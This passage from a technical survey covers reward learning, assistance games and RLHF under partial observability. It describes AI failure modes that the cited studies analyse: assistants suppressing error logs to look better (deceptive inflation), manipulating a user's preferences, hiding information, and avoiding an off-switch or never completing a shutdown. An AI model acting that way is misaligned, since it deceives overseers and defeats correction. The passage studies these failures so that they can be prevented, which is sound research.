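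They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to walk to its mother, so the correct reward function for the counterfactual agent is always the one she would name. They trained both agents by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the reward of the best policy each agent learned. The "true" figures assume that the mother's answer is correct.

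| Known about the answers | Standard agent's policy | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four equally likely | asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB or DD, equally likely | asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

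In the first row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only her actual answer changes its reward function. Going straight to the money would have been better under both candidate reward functions, so this is another case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. It then counts half of the banker's reward, although the correct reward for taking the money is zero. The agent also avoids asking when it is less certain of the parents' answer. If the parents always agree and say "banker" with probability $q$, asking the father is worth $0.7 + 9q$. The agent avoids asking when this is below 4.9, or when $q$ is below about 0.47.

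The third row is the unriggable but influenceable case. The father is closer, so the agent asks him, and half the time his answer differs from the mother's.

### Which link is right

The mother's answer is correct in this experiment only because Armstrong and colleagues chose the default policy of asking her. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent's true reward in the third row would rise from 2.45 to 5.2, and the counterfactual agent's would fall from 5.0 to 2.25. Both links are uninfluenceable, and the theorem applies equally to both. No observation in the grid could show which link is right, because neither agent receives the true reward as a signal.

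The designer must therefore supply the link between environments and rewards. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that much of this work has to come first, including defining what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also note that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process with a wrong link is worse in one respect, because the agent has reason to treat a correction only as evidence, which it interprets using that link. They suggest looking for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

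In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without a "bridging law" that connects preferences to behaviour. One such law assumes that people know their true reward function and act on it with some random error. If a person who has taken heroin asks for more, an AI that relies on this law may treat the request as evidence that the person's true reward function favours heroin, and give them more.

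Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this need not involve rigging. He distinguished two designs. In one, an estimator updates its beliefs about the reward by a fixed rule, and a separate actor tries to maximise the estimator's final score. An actor that understands the world better than the estimator can trick it into favouring a reward that is easy to satisfy. In the other design, a single agent maximises expected reward under its prior. Its beliefs account for everything it knows about how its actions affect the evidence, so it can't expect to push them in a chosen direction, though it might still offer someone heroin as a test and draw the wrong conclusion.

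Shah is right about rigging, because his argument is essentially the theorem that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. But it does little to answer Armstrong's main concern, because an agent with a bad bridging law can do serious harm without rigging anything. Shah acknowledged that the designer has to commit to some connection between rewards and behaviour, and that his argument requires the reward function to stay fixed during an episode. If heroin really changes what a person wants, that second assumption is false, and the AI's model is wrong even if its bridging law is right.

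### When the person's preferences really change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models an AI whose actions can change a person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and these functions may assign different rewards to the same event.

In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates exposure at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings at the time of each action, three exposures give $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so it will convert him. If it always uses his initial preferences, it will leave him alone. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, using his initial preferences makes the AI keep him one, and pull him back if he loses interest.

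An objective based on a person's initial preferences is uninfluenceable, because nothing the AI does can change what those preferences were, but the AI may still change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that follows this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life and rates it at −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

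Another of their objectives closely resembles the counterfactual method. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. This allows for natural changes of mind, but it fails to protect Derek and gives the AI no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that all of them either risk undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious. The most demanding standard accepts a policy only if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. If doing nothing is one of the child's options, this standard rules out the kind of sacrifice the child made. But in Bob's case, the only policy that meets the standard is doing nothing.

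They also argue that the formal model may not be enough to determine the right objective. Suppose the AI introduces Bob to exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates it until it becomes a habit. The numbers in the model could be the same, but many people would approve of this influence. This is the same difficulty as deciding which parent is right, except that here even Bob may give different answers at different times.

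Recent work on learning to assist people still restricts this kind of influence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but fixes the entire sequence before the game begins. The assistant can learn from the person's actions but cannot change what the person will want. The paper also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting.

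## Learning a reward from people who see only part of the state

In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games to fix two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the reward function it inferred might learn to want coffee for itself. Second, the usual methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot, because a good teacher would also show it things like where the spare coffee is.

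### The game and its reduction

The game has states $s$, actions $a^H$ for the person and $a^R$ for the robot, transition probabilities, a discount factor, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ with parameter $\theta$. Both players know the prior probabilities of the starting state and of $\theta$. Only the person sees $\theta$, at the start of the game, but both players see the state and each other's actions. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of $R$.

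For the robot, $\theta$ is a fixed hidden parameter, like the position of the sealed valve, and the person's actions are evidence about it. The robot cannot change $\theta$, so its learning is uninfluenceable.

Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that specifies an action for every possible $\theta$. The person applies the rule to the true $\theta$, and the coordinator updates its belief about $\theta$ from the resulting action. The POMDP's hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and there is an optimal pair of policies that depends on the history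 only through the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses among rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of choices at each step as $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$. With three actions for each player and ten values of $\theta$, this is 177,147. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that even with an exponential improvement over this method, planning is too slow for a robot to do while helping someone, and gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* (2025) instead trains a neural network to predict rewards and human actions, and uses these predictions in a tree search. The resulting assistants were much more effective than those trained with PPO,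 a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Why an expert should not always act like one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Since the reward is linear in $\theta$, the robot should act as if $\theta$ equaled its mean given what the robot has seen.

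Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is below ½, take its mean as ¼, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each, worth 1, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items would be worth 0.02 less, but the robot's would be worth 4.1 more. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

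| What the robot learns from | Expected total |
|---|---|
| nothing | 51.50 |
| an expert who ignores the robot | 69.00 |
| a person who takes the robot into account | 69.27 |
| the exact value of $\theta$ | 69.28 |

The person's teaching closes nearly all the remaining gap, although the reward has no term for teaching. However, the robot has to know that the person is teaching. If it mistook the person's choice of one of each for an ordinary expert's choice, it would conclude that $\theta$ was exactly ½. That error is harmless here but could matter in a longer game.

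### Acting, asking or waiting

An assistant can also ask the person what they want. Suppose it has to bring someone a drink and believes they want coffee with probability 0.7 and tea with probability 0.3. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking gets a truthful answer but subtracts 0.15 for the interruption. The assistant can also wait, and each step of waiting subtracts 0.1 and has a ½ chance of producing a clear clue, whichever drink the person wants.

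| What the assistant does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| bring coffee now | 0.70 |
| ask, then bring the right drink | 0.85 |
| wait for a clue, then bring the right drink | 0.80 |

The assistant should ask. If it gave coffee a probability above 0.85, it should bring coffee at once. If asking subtracted more than 0.2, it should wait instead.

The value of waiting depends on how the person behaves. Suppose people who want tea reach for the milk half the time at each step, and people who want coffee never do. If the person doesn't reach for the milk in a step, the probability that they want coffee rises from 0.7 to 0.82. Someone who knows that the assistant is watching might also reach for the milk to show that they want tea. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assumes a fixed policy for the user, so the assistant's problem is an ordinary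 POMDP, and subtracts penalties for both the user's and the assistant's actions from the reward. The solution is optimal for users who follow the assumed policy.

### Comparisons by someone who sees only a log

So far, the person has seen the whole state. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the person sees only part of the state. In RLHF, a person compares pieces of behaviour, an algorithm fits a reward function to the person's choices, and a system learns to maximise that function.

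Let $G(s)$ be the total reward of a sequence of states $s$. The standard model assumes that the person prefers $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[G(s) - G(s')]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, so with enough comparisons, the algorithm can recover $G$ up to a constant.

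A person who sees only observations $o$ has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief $B(s \mid o)$ and assume that the person compares expected rewards under this belief. If each sequence $s$ always produces the same observations $o(s)$, an algorithm that ignores the problem learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\bigl(s' \mid o(s)\bigr)\, G(s').$$

The averaging identity doesn't apply here, although this looks like averaged utility, because the person doesn't see the agent's actions. A policy's expected reward under $G_{\text{obs}}$ can therefore differ from its true expected reward. Whether a silent log results from the agent doing nothing or from it hiding a failure depends on the agent's policy, so a belief that is right for one policy is wrong for another. Training favours policies that the person's mistaken belief makes look better than they are.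 Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy disappears if the person knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another 1 if the attempt fails. The person sees only a log. If the log mentions only the driver, the person assigns some probability to a hidden failure and the rest to the assistant having stopped after installing the driver.

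Here are the true and apparent rewards for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully with probability 0.5, and the person assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure. In the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, respectively.

| Policy | True reward, case 1 | Apparent reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 | Apparent reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
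| try CUDA and log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the assistant learns to suppress errors because the person mistakes half of its hidden failures for a decision to stop. It would log everything if the person gave a hidden failure a probability above 5/6. In the second case, the person's suspicion causes a different problem. The assistant should stop after installing the driver because CUDA will probably fail, but stopping looks like a hidden failure. The assistant therefore tries to install CUDA anyway and logs the attempt to show that it isn't hiding anything.

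Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error $E^+$ as the average amount by which its behaviour looks better than it is, counting cases where it looks worse as 0. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the reverse. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher apparent reward than a reference policy, and overjustification if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower true reward than that reference policy. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole meeting telling an adviser about last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

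They prove that when RLHF leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal, the learned policy shows at least one of these failures compared with the optimal one. The proof needs only the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-,$$

where $J$ is a policy's true expected reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one. The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so either $E^+$ is higher or $E^-$ is lower. The theorem therefore classifies the ways RLHF can fail under these assumptions, but doesn't show how often it will. Nor does "deceptive" imply an intention here, since the definition concerns only the policy's effects on the person's estimates.

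### Two outcomes that look alike

Suppose the algorithm knows the person's beliefs exactly and takes them into account. It may still be unable to recover the reward. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the person gives suppression a probability of 0.2 after seeing this log. The choices then reveal only a weighted average of two rewards:

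| | Success, errors shown | Success, errors suppressed | Average over the person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Another possibility | 5 | 30 | 10 |

A person with either reward function would make the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two functions. But the functions have different optimal policies. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the second function gives 1 for logging everything and 13 for suppressing errors.

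Adding any function $G'$ to the true $G$ leaves the person's choices unchanged if $G'$ comes from rewards on states and averages to zero under the person's belief after every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of these functions the ambiguity. They prove that the comparisons determine $G$ up to an added constant and a function in this set.

Sometimes the ambiguity contains only zero, as in another example where an assistant installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, worth 5. A failed NumPy installation subtracts 1 and always appears in the log. A successful one appears only if the assistant turns on detailed logging, which subtracts 1. When the log shows nothing about NumPy, the person believes with probability 0.9 that it was installed. Stopping after Python therefore appears to be worth $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5$, and standard RLHF teaches the assistant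 to stop there. If the person's probability had been 0.1, the assistant would have learned to use detailed logging.

An algorithm that is given the person's belief can do better. It can calculate the value of a failure by comparing logs with a visible failure before Python to logs where nothing happened. It can then use the log of a visible failure after Python to calculate that stopping after Python is worth 1. If $x$ is the reward for a silent success, then $0.9x + 0.1 = 5.5$, so $x = 6$. This works because the reward is a sum over states, so a failure subtracts the same amount with or without Python.

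Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a limited error in the inferred reward, but that limit may be large. If the algorithm assumed a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would infer 6.6 for a silent success. If the person's true probability were 0.1 and the algorithm assumed 0.05, it would infer 11.

They also tested four versions of these examples with a simulated person. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the algorithm that knew the person's beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the ambiguity remained, so they attribute that success to luck.

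### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, since nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states. The reward is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the person's feedback is the same weighted sum over the features they believe are present.

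Suppose the person in the CUDA example cares about four features: the driver, a working copy of CUDA, a failed attempt and suppressed errors. Suppressing errors now subtracts 1 whether or not the attempt succeeds, and the person scores each log instead of comparing logs.

| Log | Features the person believes are present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| failure without the driver | failure | −5 |
| driver, then failure | driver, failure | −4 |
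| empty | failure and suppression, each to degree 0.5 | −3 |
| driver, then success | driver, CUDA, and suppression to degree 0.2 | 10.8 |

The algorithm can work down the table to infer that a failure is worth −5, the driver 1, suppression −1 and CUDA 10. The ambiguity has disappeared because the algorithm can use what it learns about suppression from the empty log to interpret the success. Lang and Forré prove that this happens whenever the person's beliefs about the observations linearly cover all the feature combinations that can occur.

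This depends on having the right features. In the original example, the person minded suppression only when the attempt failed, and these four features can't represent that. Finding the features in the person's head is part of the pointers problem. Lang and Forré therefore extend their result to belief models that are not exact but "cover" the true model, meaning that they can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback compatible with the true model. A model covers the person's if its features can be translated linearly into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models.

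Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They train a monitor to examine everything the agent did and reward it for exposing deception. This addresses the cause more directly, as long as someone can record the agent's actions and check the monitor's claims.

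### When a helpful assistant hides something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant that shares a person's goals can still have reason to hide information from them. In these games, the person and the assistant each have their own observations, and neither necessarily sees the whole state. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action has the same effects on the state and reward but gives the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding noise, without knowing the state.

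If the person sees everything the assistant sees, some optimal assistant never interferes. For example, suppose an assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person should not run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person can check whether the installation succeeded and run the experiment only if it did, for an expected value of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the one Lang and colleagues describe.

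Private information can give an assistant a reason to remove some of what a person sees. Suppose someone asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones work with the person's other software, but it can communicate this only by deleting entries. If only one of five listed versions is compatible, deleting the other four raises the person's chance of choosing correctly from 20% to 100%. In this game, every optimal assistant deletes entries.

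If a person knows only that the assistant has deleted some entries, they learn less than they would from the full list. But if they know that it deletes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell which version to install, which they couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy, as in the second case, rather than by its separate actions.

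They avoid calling this deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that about 70% of the things the person considers 70% likely are true. Interference can leave the person more uncertain, but not systematically wrong. In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, knowing the policy also eliminates the gap between true and apparent reward. In practice, people seldom know an assistant's policy, so whether a deleted entry misleads someone depends partly on what the designers have told them.

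The assistant no longer needs to delete entries if it can send messages freely and the person understands them. Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and are sometimes misunderstood, so they still expect interference to matter in practice.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what someone wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers that both lack graphics chips, and the assistant will later have to choose between one with graphics chips and one without. The assistant could make one of the first two appear to have graphics chips and see which one the person picks. This is harder to defend than deleting entries, because a person who didn't know about the policy would falsely believe that the computer had graphics chips. The assistant has no incentive to do this if the person can state the preference, or is willing to signal it through a choice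 that is otherwise worse.

Human error can also make interference helpful. In another example, one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary says only which option is better. Suppose the person chooses according to the formula for $\sigma$ above, with $\beta = 1$. After reading the summary, the person compares an expected 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, the person makes more mistakes when the values are 1 and 0, so the average falls to 3.86 despite the extra information. This result depends on how the formula models mistakes, since someone who always chose the better option would get 4 either way.

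*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) similarly finds that an optimal assistant may sometimes avoid giving a person the chance to switch it off, even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a plan is worth 3 or −2 with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. If the assistant always lets the person decide, the person allows the plan, for an expected value of 0.5. If it goes ahead with good plans and defers only on bad ones, a person who knows this will switch it off whenever it defers, for an expected value of 1.5. Letting the two exchange limited messages can make the assistant defer less often, although it never lowers the reward they can expect.

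### Means mistaken for ends

Choices depend on what people expect to happen next as well as on what they think has happened. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that found her a healthier ice cream would help her more than one that cooked more vegetables.

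They show how much harm this confusion can do in an environment with three states. The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of reaching the instrumental state, which has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward $M$ and from which it can return to the common state.

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete a cycle and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Suppose the learned reward function gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1, and is otherwise correct. Under the learned function, staying there earns 1 per step and completing the cycle earns $101/102 \approx 0.99$ per step, so the agent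 stays in the instrumental state forever.

A learned reward can easily contain such an error, because people value the instrumental state for what follows it. A state's value is the total future reward that an optimal agent expects from it, relative to the long-run average. The instrumental state's reward is 1 lower than the common state's, but its value is about 97 higher. An agent that optimizes a learned reward that is 98% true reward and 2% value completes the cycle, but with 3% value it stays in the instrumental state. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the agent gets the worst possible average reward if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

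Standard reward learning can cause much more mixing than this. Marklund and colleagues use a model of choice from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), in which people judge a short piece of behaviour by the rewards during it plus the value of the state where it ends. The standard algorithm accounts only for the rewards. If someone compares single steps from the same state, their choices reveal the difference in value between the states those steps lead to, and the algorithm treats this as a difference in reward. With enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the example above, the agent then stays in the instrumental state.

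The person in this model sees the state perfectly and predicts the future correctly. So even if RLHF showed people everything that happened, it would still have to separate what they want now from what they expect to gain later. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high on the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that if someone wants an AI to shut down, a learned reward might favour steps towards shutdown. The AI could then keep taking such steps and never shut down.

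Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect similar failures where the best states are hard to revisit and an agent can stay in a state that is only a step towards them. Rewarding progress need not cause this failure, because an agent that gets a reward for each increase in value and an equal penalty for each decrease gains nothing extra by staying on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues also cite work showing that a learned reward preserves the best policies if it measures exactly how good each action is compared with the best available one, though approximations of this measure did poorly in experiments.
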